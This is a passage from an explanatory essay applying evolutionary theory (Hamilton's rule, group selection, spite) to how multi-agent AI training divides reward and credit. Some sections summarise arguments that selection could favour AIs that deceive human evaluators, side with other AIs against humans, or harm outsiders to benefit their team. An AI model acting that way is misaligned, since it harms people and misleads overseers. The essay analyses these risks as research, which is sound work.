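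Random exploration can also lead agents to help. For one form of Q-learning with a constant amount of randomness, called the temperature, Garrido-Merchán gives a replicator equation with an extra term that acts like mutation, pushing the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. In the donation game, a selfish agent settles at helping 27% of the time when the temperature is 1 and 12% of the time when it is 0.5. Some of the help seen among trained agents may be due only to this exploration.

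### Where selection acts on AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. If every improvement counts as selection, the sceptic's objection disappears, but so does any reason to expect Hamilton's rule. Selection in the strict sense needs variants that get copied at different rates because of their traits, and copies that inherit those traits. At least three practices in AI development can meet that standard:

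| Practice | What varies | What the copies inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Agents that train side by side | The parent's learned parameters and its training settings, often with small changes to the settings |
| Choosing among checkpoints | Saved versions of a model | All the learned parameters, if further training starts from the chosen version |
| Copying models that users prefer | Models on offer | Identical parameters in further copies; perhaps only data, design or imitated behaviour in successors |

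In population-based training, a developer regularly overwrites weak agents with copies of strong ones. Wang and colleagues evolved their policies in much the same way. Unlike animal offspring, the copies start with everything the parent has learned. Relatedness does matter here, because Bergstrom's calculation describes the case where agents are copied according to their own scores.

Choosing a checkpoint for release is a form of selection, but it produces no next generation unless someone trains the chosen checkpoint further. The chosen version also keeps traits that nobody tested. A developer who tested only on A questions would have picked Alice. If the tests involve one model working alone, how it treats other agents doesn't affect whether it is chosen.

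Inheritance is least clear-cut when companies copy what users like. When a company runs more copies of a popular model, the copies inherit everything. A successor trained from scratch may inherit only the data and design, and a rival company may imitate the behaviour. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that this borrowing across lineages, along with large redesigns, makes AI development a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. For Hamilton's rule, then, which company made two models may be a poor guide to their relatedness. One would have to measure how often the trait itself occurs in the agents that receive the help.

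### Would selection make AIs selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI even though people build it. He argues that AIs meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, since they vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. Competing companies will adopt whatever works best. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread.

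"Selfish" here means spreading one's own information, intentionally or not. Hendrycks often applies the word to AIs that are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. He expects kin selection to produce such AIs, because AIs have more in common with each other than with humans.

This step doesn't follow from Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks reverses the inequality in the rule, which says that helping spreads when the cost-benefit ratio c/b is less than relatedness r. He also makes the mistake behind Washburn's paradox by comparing raw similarity (humans are closer to cows than to AIs). If AIs compete mainly with other AIs for users and computing power, two AIs picked at random have a relatedness of zero. Selection could favour helping copies of the same model, but not helping AIs in general.

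Solidarity among AIs against humans requires the two groups to compete for the same places. Suppose half the competitors are humans and half are AIs, and every AI has a trait that no human has. Relatedness for that trait is then 1 between AIs and −1 between an AI and a human. Hendrycks expects AIs to displace people from jobs and eventually from power, but his kin selection argument depends on that prediction and so can't be used to support it.

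He also expects group selection to make groups of AIs kind to their own members and vicious to other groups, and to leave humans out once humans no longer contribute anything. People still supply the computing power and decide which systems to run, so a successful group would presumably include some of them. Selection between groups also requires groups that differ, compete as wholes and produce new groups like themselves. Rival companies' fleets of agents might meet these requirements, but AIs and humans as two opposing groups do not.

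Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that AI development resembles domestication. People control which AIs get copied and may favour docility, as animal breeders often have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness produces AIs that flatter their users, which is the opposite of selfishness. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an article in Quillette magazine, Boudry reports that the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

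Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeders and argues that people under competitive pressure end up choosing whatever the competition rewards. Muir's hens suggest that Hendrycks is at least partly right. Muir had full control over which birds bred, but the hens still became aggressive because he scored them on the wrong thing.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deception. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets. If deceiving the human evaluators gets a lineage more computing power than its ability alone would, evolution selects for both deception and ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. The model doesn't include communication between AIs, so it doesn't show whether they would help each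 other.

If helping users gets a model copied more often, the help is not altruism in Hamilton's sense. A model that treats people well could spread for that reason alone, without kinship or groups. This works only while people control the copying, and only for the kinds of help they notice.

A more hopeful argument is that groups of altruistic AIs could outcompete groups of selfish ones. Among animals, impostors and selfish mutants undermine altruistic groups, but AIs might be able to inspect each other's code and keep impostors out. An AI that designs another also has a reason to pass on its own goals, which could make selfish mutants less common.

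An imperfect inspection can be accurate enough to favor altruism. Suppose a test classifies both types correctly 90% of the time, and agents meet only those with the same result. If half the population is altruistic, an altruist meets another altruist with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A selfish agent meets an altruist with probability 0.18, so r is the difference, 0.64. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, altruism is favored when r is above 1/3. The table gives r for other cases.

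| Share of altruists | Test 80% accurate | Test 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Altruists need a better test for recognising each other when they are rare, so it is hard for them to get started. Reading a neural network's parameters also reveals much less about its behaviour than reading ordinary code does. And if the altruists keep learning from their own rewards, training may remove the helping before selection can favour it, which probably happened to Wang and colleagues' agents under assortative matching alone. Even if the argument works, it shows only that AIs might be good to each other, and humans would benefit only if the altruism extended to them.

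### Ngo's claims about training agents together

Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Ngo thinks all eight claims are worth investigating but doesn't believe that all are true as stated. Four of them are about multi-agent training: that it is one of the most likely routes to AGI, that it is one of the most dangerous, that standard safety techniques won't work for it, and that it makes new ones possible.

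The argument for danger is that competition with other people plausibly gave humans their skill at deception and their hunger for power. Learning agents could acquire the same traits without natural selection if one agent gains reward when another loses it. Under full team reward, an agent that deceives a teammate lowers its own training reward whenever the deception reduces the team's total reward. The danger of the training should therefore depend heavily on the reward weights, not only on the number of agents.

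Ngo doubts standard safety techniques because it is hard to predict what agents will learn from each other. Evolution selected humans only for reproductive success, yet they ended up with language. Rewarding Barzdukas and colleagues' model for correct answers to A questions made it refuse every B question. This is a small example of reward producing something its formula doesn't mention, and neither it nor the human example depends on relatedness.

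Readers of the post disagreed about whether multi-agent training would include group selection for honesty. An ordinary training run does not include it by the standards of the biological models, because honest groups never replace dishonest ones. A shared reward could still favour honesty when honesty helps teammates enough.

The other four claims are about AIs in use. Ngo expects the first AGIs to arrive when many other AIs are nearly as capable, and developers to run many copies that work together. These copies are as similar as clones, but they will cooperate only if training rewarded cooperation or if developers keep or discard whole collectives based on how well they perform. The last two claims, about coordination failures and conflict, concern strategic behaviour between AIs and don't depend on evolutionary theory.

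### Predictions to test

Biology can't prove how a trained agent will behave, but it can suggest experiments in which w and r favour different behaviour. Suppose a developer trains agents on the donation game with w = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, and pairs them at random. Training favours helping because wb is 1.5, which exceeds c. The developer also periodically replaces some agents with copies of others, in proportion to the copied agents' own scores across the whole population. Because relatedness is zero, this copying favours agents that help less.

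If copying is frequent enough to matter, the population should slowly fill with agents that are bad at learning to help. If training is much faster than copying, helping should survive. The developer could then make agents meet copies of themselves more often. Once r rises above 1/3, copying should favour helping too, and agents that are bad at learning to help should stop spreading. If they kept spreading anyway, there would be something important about these agents that relatedness doesn't capture.

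## How training algorithms divide credit among agents

When a developer copies the most successful agents, helping can spread among agents that mostly meet copies of themselves. Who meets whom does not have the same effect under gradient training. There, whether agents learn to help depends on credit assignment, which is how the algorithm decides which agent's actions to reinforce for which rewards. Changing only the credit assignment can make the same agents in the same game learn to help or to refuse.

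### Copies that share one policy

Suppose two agents play the donation game and both run the same policy, so every update changes both. Each scores b − c if both help and nothing if neither does, which gives some reason to expect them to learn to help each other.

Policy gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that the algorithm credits to it. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two agents' rewards in one round. Let g₁ be the small change to the policy that makes agent 1's action in that round more likely, and g₂ the same for agent 2's action. The change that raises the sum of the rewards fastest is the average, over many rounds, of

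(R₁ + R₂)(g₁ + g₂) = R₁g₁ + R₂g₂ + R₂g₁ + R₁g₂.

The terms R₁g₁ and R₂g₂ credit each agent's action with its own reward. R₂g₁ credits agent 1's action with agent 2's reward, and R₁g₂ does the reverse.

Agent 1's help lowers R₁ by c and raises R₂ by b. R₁ also depends on the help agent 1 receives, but agent 1 is equally likely to receive help whether it helps or refuses, so this effect averages out. R₁g₁ therefore pushes the policy away from helping with strength c, while R₂g₁ pushes it towards helping with strength b. The same holds for agent 2's action, with the rewards swapped.

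| Terms the algorithm keeps | Total push towards helping | Training favours helping when |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | −2c | Never |
| Own reward, plus w times the other's | 2(wb − c) | wb > c |
| All four in full (team reward) | 2(b − c) | b > c |

When trained only on its own reward, the policy learns to refuse, as two separate learners do. If b = 3, c = 1 and the policy helps half the time, the sum of both agents' rewards averages 3 when an agent helps and 1 when it refuses, so team reward teaches the same policy to help.

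Identical copies therefore do not automatically learn to help each other. For clones, r is 1, so Hamilton's rule favours helping whenever b > c. But an algorithm that keeps only the own-reward terms treats the other copy as part of the environment, as it would a stranger. With partial reward sharing, the condition for helping is wb > c whether or not the agents share a policy, as the inclusive fitness view of reward weights predicts.

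An agent's own reward could still train agents to help if the algorithm credited it to both agents' actions. The average of R₁(g₁ + g₂) pushes towards helping with strength b − c. A developer could get the same result by testing slightly different versions of the policy, always using the same version for both agents, and keeping the one that scores best. Each version then interacts only with itself, so r is 1. The assortment view gives the right answer here, even though the agents don't share any reward.

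Hamilton's rule can also reappear when agents share the random numbers they use to choose their actions. Suppose both copies use the same random number a fraction r of the time and independent ones otherwise. An agent that helps is then helped more often than one that refuses, and the push from R₁g₁ becomes rb − c. Responding alike to the same instructions isn't enough, because the update compares different actions taken under the same instructions.

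### Credit that fades with distance

Designers can also give each pair of agents a different weight. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with simulated traffic lights. An agent at each intersection chooses every five seconds which directions get a green light, and loses reward for queues on the incoming lanes. It trains on its own reward, plus α times the rewards of intersections one road link away, α² times those two links away, and so on. At α = 0 each agent trains only on its own reward, and at α = 1 they all train on team reward.

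The weight on an agent d steps away is therefore w = α^d. In a line of agents with α = 0.5, the thresholds for helping happen to be the same as for Hamilton's relatives:

| Steps away | Reward weight | An agent should help when | Relatives with the same r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | b > 2c | Full siblings |
| 2 | 1/4 | b > 4c | Half-siblings |
| 3 | 1/8 | b > 8c | First cousins |

If helping gives three times what it costs, each agent should help its immediate neighbours and nobody else.

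Chu and colleagues used α = 0.75, which extends this to agents three steps away. Because the weights add up, these agents are less self-centred than the discount suggests. In a five-by-five grid of intersections, the middle agent gives the rewards of the other 24 a combined weight about 12 times that of its own reward.

In that grid, the agents with discounted rewards scored an average of −414, where zero would mean no queues or waiting. Agents trained on the whole network's undiscounted reward scored −845. A fixed rule that always gave the green light to the lanes with the most approaching traffic scored −972. In a simulation of 30 intersections in Monaco, the average delay at an intersection was about 24 seconds with discounted rewards, 61 with undiscounted ones and 66 with the fixed rule. But the agents with discounted rewards also received information about their neighbours' latest policies,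 so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the discount.

The discount may help because distant rewards are harder to predict from local information, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020) points out. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mixes each light's reward with its neighbours' rewards, and also warns that agents struggle with credit assignment when everyone gets the global reward. Designers haven't settled on discounting, though. *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Traffic Coordination* (2026) gives every light the same reward, based on average waiting time across the network.

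An agent with distance-based reward weights can learn to help whichever agent is next to it or to help one particular agent. If its neighbour is always the same during training, both habits earn exactly the same reward, so the weights alone can't be used to predict which one it will learn. If a developer later swaps the neighbour with an agent from the far end of the line, an agent that learned to help whichever agent is next to it will help the newcomer, but one that learned to help its original neighbour may not. Chu and colleagues' agents observe traffic and their neighbours' recent policies, so they would probably treat a new neighbour much like the old one.

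If neighbours change often during training, agents can learn to help whoever is adjacent at the time. If the algorithm weights each reward by the distance between the agents when the reward arrives, and the recipient moves from one step away to three before it benefits, the helper's weight on that benefit falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Helping then increases the helper's weighted reward only when b > 8c. Agents in a moving population should therefore prefer to give help that benefits the recipient quickly. This is nearly the opposite of Taylor's result, in which the help that can evolve is given just before dispersal. *EMVLight* (2022) uses the same discount, and its emergency vehicles move through the network, but the traffic lights that learn stay where they are, so the paper doesn't test this prediction.

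### Scores measured against the group

Many algorithms reinforce an action only if it does better than some average. If an agent's average comes from the agents it interacts with, reward sharing stops working.

Suppose n agents interact, and each has a training reward of its own reward plus w times everyone else's. With T for the group's total reward, agent i's training reward is

S_i = (1 − w)R_i + wT.

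The average training reward in the group is (1 − w)T/n + wT. If the algorithm subtracts this average from S_i, the shared part wT disappears and leaves

(1 − w)(R_i − T/n).

The agent's own reward makes up part of T, so it counts for (1 − w)(1 − 1/n) in total. Each other agent's reward counts for −(1 − w)/n. Dividing the second by the first gives the effective weight on another agent's reward:

−1/(n − 1).

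For every w below 1, sharing has no effect on the agents' incentives, and they remain rivals. The factor (1 − w) only makes the updates smaller, and it cancels if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as is common. At w = 1 all the agents have the same score, so they learn nothing from training.

The donation game shows the effect with two players. One helps and the other refuses, so their rewards are −1 and 3:

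| Reward weight w | Helper's training reward | Refuser's training reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 and +2 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | −0.2 and +0.2 | −1 and +1 |

At w = 0.5 or 0.9, the algorithm discourages helping even though the helper would have earned less training reward by refusing.

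The effective weight is also a relatedness. If only one member of a group of n carries a gene, the gene's frequency in the group is 1/n, and the carrier's relatedness to any other member is (0 − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n) = −1/(n − 1). For n = 2 this is −1, the same as the relatedness between two honeybee queens fighting over one colony. Training can even favour spite, because an agent in a group of five does better by giving up 1 unit of reward if this makes a groupmate lose more than 4. In Taylor's model, local competition cancels the advantage of helping relatives in a similar way, though the helper's own share of the benefit still counts there.

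This problem arises only when the algorithm compares agents that can affect each other's rewards. The usual method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares separate attempts that don't interact. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the version for teams, in which the whole team attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets one score. The algorithm subtracts the average over all attempts from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and passes the result to every agent that took part.

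Suppose two separate pairs play the donation game. One player helps in the first pair, and nobody helps in the second. The first pair's total is 2 and the second's is 0, so the average is 1. Both players in the first pair get +1, and both in the second get −1. This reinforces helping, but in this round it also reinforces the refusal of the helper's partner. It takes many more rounds to establish that refusing did not raise the score.

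This works only if the attempts stay separate. If eight attempts could exchange messages but each was scored on its own answer, an attempt that shared a good idea would raise the average that the algorithm subtracts from its own score. Each of the other attempts' scores would have an effective weight of −1/7, relative to a weight of 1 on its own.

### How teams of language models get their rewards

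Most published methods for training teams of language models give the whole team a single score. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) compares whole attempts because training another model to estimate how well the team is doing takes a lot of compute and is unstable at this scale. *DecArena* (2026), which evaluates large teams without a central leader, also compares whole attempts, eight per task.

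The group selection view fits this arrangement best. Training makes each successful attempt more likely as a whole, and no agent gains by outscoring a teammate, because there are no individual scores. Since agents have no individual reward to give up, this kind of training rewards cooperation without testing altruism. An agent that neglects its assignment to help a teammate loses nothing as long as the final result improves.

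In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of separate models with one joint reward, using a method called MAGRPO. In the coding task, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main program, without access to each other's work. On problems chosen because they divide naturally, untrained pairs passed 40% of the tests and trained pairs passed 71%. Pairs that could revise their code after receiving error messages reached 75%. A single model slightly larger than the pair combined passed 63% before training and 67% after.

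The pair's score for cooperation rose from 24% to 84%, but the reward included a bonus for using the helper function, so it partly rewarded cooperation directly. Liu and colleagues compared the trained pairs with untrained pairs and single models, not with pairs trained on individual rewards, so the results show that training a pair with a joint reward works, but not that the reward had to be shared.

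The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that MAGRPO doesn't directly address free riding, and describes a method that adds a Shapley value to the team's reward. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result when it joins the team, averaged over every possible joining order. In the donation game, if an absent agent counts as one that refuses, a helper's value is b − c and a refuser's is zero, whatever their teammates do. Shapley values therefore favour the same actions as team reward, but without the noise from other agents' choices.

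In research teams, a lead agent splits a question into parts, and subagents search for information and report back. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one small model for both roles and gave every agent in an attempt the same credit. This keeps all the terms in the earlier derivation that credit one copy's action with the team's result. The paper also averaged the updates over the agents in each attempt, so the lead agent couldn't gain influence over training just by creating more subagents.

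The agents filled in tables of facts and were scored on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. The trained team scored 40%, the same team without training 31%, and a single trained agent 28%. The untrained team got worse when it grew to ten subagents, while the trained team kept improving. Using the trained model only as the lead agent or only as the subagents gave part of the benefit, and using it for both gave the most. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can't show whether the lead agent or a subagent caused a failure.

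*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mixes shared and individual credit. Its method, M-GRPO, trains separate models for the main agent and the subagent. The main agent's reward depends on its own answer (90% for correctness and 10% for format). The subagent's reward is 40% for the main agent's correctness, 50% for another model's rating of the subagent's own work, and 10% for format. Only the subagent's reward therefore depends directly on the other agent's score. The subagent increases its reward by accepting a lower rating for its own work if each point it loses raises the main agent's correctness by more than 1.25 points.

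M-GRPO compares each subagent report with the average of all 64 reports on the same question, eight from each of eight attempts, so it partly compares teammates with each other. Teammates still keep most of the credit they share for the main agent's answer. If that answer changes from wrong to right, the eight reports in that attempt each gain 0.4, while the average rises by only 0.05. If Hong and colleagues had compared reports only within a single attempt, the average would also have risen by 0.4 and cancelled the gain.

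On three sets of research questions, training both agents consistently worked better than training only the main agent. Hong and colleagues call the balance between 40% and 50% crucial, because too much shared credit is noisy and too much individual credit rewards work that doesn't help the team. That is plausible, but their comparisons don't vary the two percentages.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) avoids the problem by training only the lead agent. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and their reports are part of what the lead agent observes. Since training reinforces nothing the subagents do, no reward weight applies to them. The lead agent is rewarded mainly for the quality of the final result. Early in training, it also got a bonus for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do all the work itself. A second bonus, for subagents that finished their tasks,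 discouraged it from creating pointless ones. On broad searches, the team scored 79.0% against 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures show the benefit of having a team, but not whether freezing the subagents was better than training them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that question in *From Delegation to Coordination*. They trained the same starting model in three ways on the same data, with all the agents sharing a policy. The first method trains only the lead agent, and the second gives the lead agent and subagents the same team credit. In the third, a separate model with access to the correct answer labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports get credit when the team does well but no blame when it does badly. Harmful reports can get only blame, and neutral reports can get either.

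| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Same credit for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Credit filtered by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

(Steps count only the longest of any searches that run in parallel.)

When every agent received the same credit, the model wrote fewer helpful reports than it had before this training. Team reward was apparently too noisy a signal for the subagents, even though every agent benefited when the team did. The differences in correct answers are small, and the improvement in reports under filtered credit is partly expected because training used the same kind of labels as the evaluation. This overlap doesn't explain the decline under shared credit, because that version never used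 the labels.

Filtering doesn't remove free riding either. About 59% of reports under filtered credit were neutral, a label that includes duplicated work and cautious searches that found nothing. Subagents with neutral reports still shared fully in the team's successes and failures.

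## Whether sharing inside a group breeds hostility outside it

Team credit gives agents a reason to help their teammates, but most teams also affect people and agents who get no share of the reward. Training agents to work for their group could make them treat everyone else badly. Helping one's own group at a loss to oneself while being hostile to outsiders is called parochial altruism, and simple arithmetic shows how training could produce it.

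Suppose there are two groups of four agents. Each agent trains on its own reward plus 0.5 times the reward of each of its three teammates, and puts no weight on the four outsiders. An agent can carry out a raid that lowers its own reward by 1, raises each teammate's by 1 and lowers each outsider's by 2. The raid changes the raider's training reward by −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5, so training favours raiding, even though the raid lowers the eight agents' total reward by 6.

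A selfish agent would not make this raid, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. The raid becomes worthwhile when the weight on teammates exceeds 1/3, and with full team reward it is worth +2. Sharing makes an agent willing to take losses for its group, which can include losses from attacking outsiders.

If the agent also gives each outsider's reward a weight v, the raid is worth 0.5 − 8v, and training stops favouring it once v is above 0.0625. This threshold would rise to 0.125 if the raid took only 1 from each outsider, even though the eight agents would still lose 2 in total. With full team reward inside each group, the threshold for the original raid is 0.25.

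### Indifference, favouritism and harm

"Hostility" can mean three things. An agent is indifferent to outsiders if their gains and losses don't affect what it does. It shows in-group favouritism if it does things for teammates that it would not do for outsiders. It actively harms outsiders if it leaves them worse off than if it had done nothing. The table shows what four acts are worth to an agent in the two-group example, each at a cost of 1 to itself.

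| Act | Effect on others | v = 0 | v = 0.1 | v = −1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a teammate | One teammate gains 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Help an outsider | One outsider gains 3 | −1 | −0.7 | −2 |
| Raid | Teammates gain 1 each, outsiders lose 2 each | +0.5 | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| Vandalism | Outsiders lose 2 each | −1 | −1.8 | +1.7 |

At v = 0 the agent is indifferent to outsiders. In practice it favours its teammates and raids when it gains from raiding, but it has no reason to vandalise. At v = 0.1 it still favours its teammates but no longer raids. It gains from vandalism only if v is below −1/8. Ordinary reward sharing doesn't produce negative weights, but some designs do. OpenAI Five, for example, gave each enemy's reward a weight of −1/3 at a team spirit of 0.5.

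Most of the evidence on group bias comes from experiments in which agents can only help or refuse. Such experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because an agent refuses outsiders in all three columns.

### Spite

Spite, which lowers the number of surviving offspring of both actor and victim, needs negative relatedness because the benefit b in Hamilton's rule is then negative too. Patel and colleagues define relatedness here by comparing the victims with the bystanders who gain from reduced competition:

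r = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂),

where Q₁ is the chance that a victim shares the actor's gene variant and Q₂ is the chance that a bystander does. Suppose no victims share it but half the bystanders do, so that r = −1. The actor gives up one offspring to make the victims lose three. If the number of places in the next generation is fixed, the bystanders gain four, and two of those carry the variant. The variant has lost one copy and gained two. If the actor chose its victims at random, Q₁ would equal Q₂ and r would be zero, so spite could not evolve.

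Hamilton suggested in 1970 that small populations might be an exception. If relatedness is measured against a whole population of N, everybody else has a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) to the actor. The same is true among agents scored against their own group's average. Other biologists concluded that animals in small populations might harm each other indiscriminately, for example by defending territories larger than they can use. Patel and colleagues argue that this harm is merely selfish. In a population of five, an animal that gives up one offspring to free six places regains an average of 1.2 places for its own offspring, compared with only 0.06 in a population of 100.

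*Spite and the scale of competition* (Gardner and West, 2004) shows that local competition favours spite, though it holds back altruism between relatives. Harm helps the actor's variant only if the victims' replacements are more likely to carry it than the victims were. This is more likely when the actor's relatives compete directly with the victims. *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) applies the theory to bacteria that poison rival strains. In experiments with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, spiteful strains did better when competition was local.

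For AI agents, the corresponding risk comes from how developers compare groups. If two groups compete for a fixed number of copies, either one increases its share by vandalising the other. Vandalism brings no such gain if the developer keeps every group that reaches a set score.

### Green beards and tags

Population structure can favour one's own kind without any attacks on others. The simplest mechanism is a green beard, a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them treat other carriers better. The name comes from an imaginary gene for green beards. A real example is the fire ant gene that leads workers to kill queens lacking the gene's odour. Helpful green beards are vulnerable to mutants that display the mark but don't help.

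In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated a looser arrangement with 100 agents. Each agent has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helps another agent only if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent gets three chances per generation to help a randomly chosen agent. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which inherit both numbers with occasional mutations.

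Agents helped 73.6% of the time, although they had no memory and rarely met the same partner twice. This high rate depended on agents having enough encounters and giving up little when they helped. The rate was 4.3% when agents had two chances to help per generation instead of three, and 2.2% when helpers gave up 0.6 each time.

These agents were also very choosy. Their average tolerance was 0.019, so a typical agent would help only those whose tags fell within a band covering less than 4% of the possible range. Help was common because three quarters or more of the population usually had nearly the same tag. Tolerance in this dominant group drifted upwards until eventually a mutant appeared with a similar tag and a lower tolerance, and it received help from many agents while helping few. Its descendants became the new dominant group and the old one died out. One group replaced another even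 though the most harmful thing any agent did was refuse to help.

In the model, tolerance cannot fall below zero, so agents with identical tags have to help each other. When critics reran the simulation with agents that could refuse to help others with the same tag, the rate of helping fell to about 1.5%. A tag then no longer showed whether its bearer would help, a weakness that green beards share. The model's designers replied that this change created refusers unusually often, and that when refusers are less common, cooperation survives to a degree that depends on the other settings.

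In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model of ethnocentrism, each agent has a group marker and two inherited rules, one for its own group and one for outsiders, so it can help everyone, nobody, only its own group or only outsiders. The agents live on a grid and play the prisoner's dilemma (of which the donation game is one version) with their neighbours, and a bias towards their own group evolves. Offspring settle next to their parents, so a neighbour with the same marker is probably a relative, and the marker may be little more than a sign of kinship. Jansson (2013) argues in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* that the model adds little to our understanding of why people treat strangers differently according to their group.

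*Effects of Group-based Agents on Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a student paper by de Jong at Delft University of Technology, finds a similar pattern in repeated games. Its simulation starts with 2,500 agents on a grid, each with one evolving strategy for its own clan and another for outsiders. Agents choose each move based on the results of the last three games with that category of opponent. The agents evolved to cooperate more with their own clan and defect more against others, especially if they preferred to mate within the clan.

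In another version, de Jong grouped agents by shared ancestors instead of clans. Agents that could remember up to four ancestors cooperated more within the family and defected more outside it than agents that could remember up to 40. De Jong suggests that large families split into local subgroups with different strategies, which limits cooperation within the family as a whole. Each setting had only five runs.

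This simulation uses the payoffs of a donation game with b = 11 and c = 1, except that each player also loses 5 per game. An agent that runs out of energy dies, so refusing to help outsiders can kill them. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether one blames the agent that refuses or the built-in loss of 5. The agents have no separate option to attack.

### Altruism and war

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulate 20 groups of 26 foragers that can attack each other, under conditions meant to resemble those of early humans. One gene determines whether a person is altruistic, and another determines whether that person is parochial or tolerant.

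Altruism and parochialism each lower an individual's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a fund that the whole group shares, and gets back less than 0.001 of it. Tolerant people gain up to 0.026 per generation from peaceful contact with tolerant people in another group, and parochial people miss out on this gain. Only people with both traits fight, so fighters bear both losses and selection within each group works against them.

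War can more than make up for this. Two groups may fight if their relations are hostile and one has a larger share of fighters. In the main simulations, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the losing group, and it kills more of them when the difference in fighters is larger. The winners' offspring then take the empty places.

The simulated populations spent most of their time near one of two states:

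| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are parochial altruists | 4% | About two thirds |
| Share of contacts between groups that are hostile | 24% | About three quarters |

In the model's warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles put the figure for early humans at more than three times that, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing. Simulated populations sometimes moved from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

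Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread without the other. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and parochial people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives for the group. Groups with many parochial altruists win wars, mostly against groups with fewer of them, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Choi and Bowles caution that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism.

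The model gives strong reason for caution about selecting whole groups of agents by how well they do against each other, but it is less relevant to reward sharing. In the model, altruism became common only with the help of war, whereas a designer can produce it simply by raising a reward weight. The warlike outcome also depends on the winners gaining something valuable, which in the model is the losers' places.

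### Agents that form their own teams

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), from OpenAI, reports the most informative experiment with trained agents on this question. Agents are divided into new random teams at the start of every episode (one run of a game), and some teams have only one member. Random weights determine how much each agent's training counts its own reward and those of its teammates. In a team of two, the partner's reward has more weight than the agent's own about half the time.

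The agents get only noisy information about these weights, and some get better information than others. An agent often has to work out from another agent's behaviour whether that agent is a friend. Baker then tests the agents without reward sharing.

One test was a repeated donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. Agents trained only on their own reward ended up refusing to help. Agents trained with the random teams helped each other, but refused more often when their partner always refused. This reciprocity never appeared when agents trained with nearly equal sharing and full information about the weights. In a version with three agents taking turns, an agent was also more likely to refuse a partner it had seen refuse others, even if the two had never played each other.

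A second game, Prisoner's Buddy, was about forming teams. In each round, every agent picks another agent or nobody. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. If the choice is not mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 and the one it picked gains 1. Groups of five selfish agents formed no teams and earned about zero. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode, and pairing always leaves at least one agent out in a group of five.

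Being left out was much worse in Oasis, a simulated world where three agents need food but there is only enough for two. Agents can attack each other, and dead agents return after a delay. Selfish agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. Baker's agents died less often and earned more, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Two agents had learned to work together and mostly keep the third away from the food.

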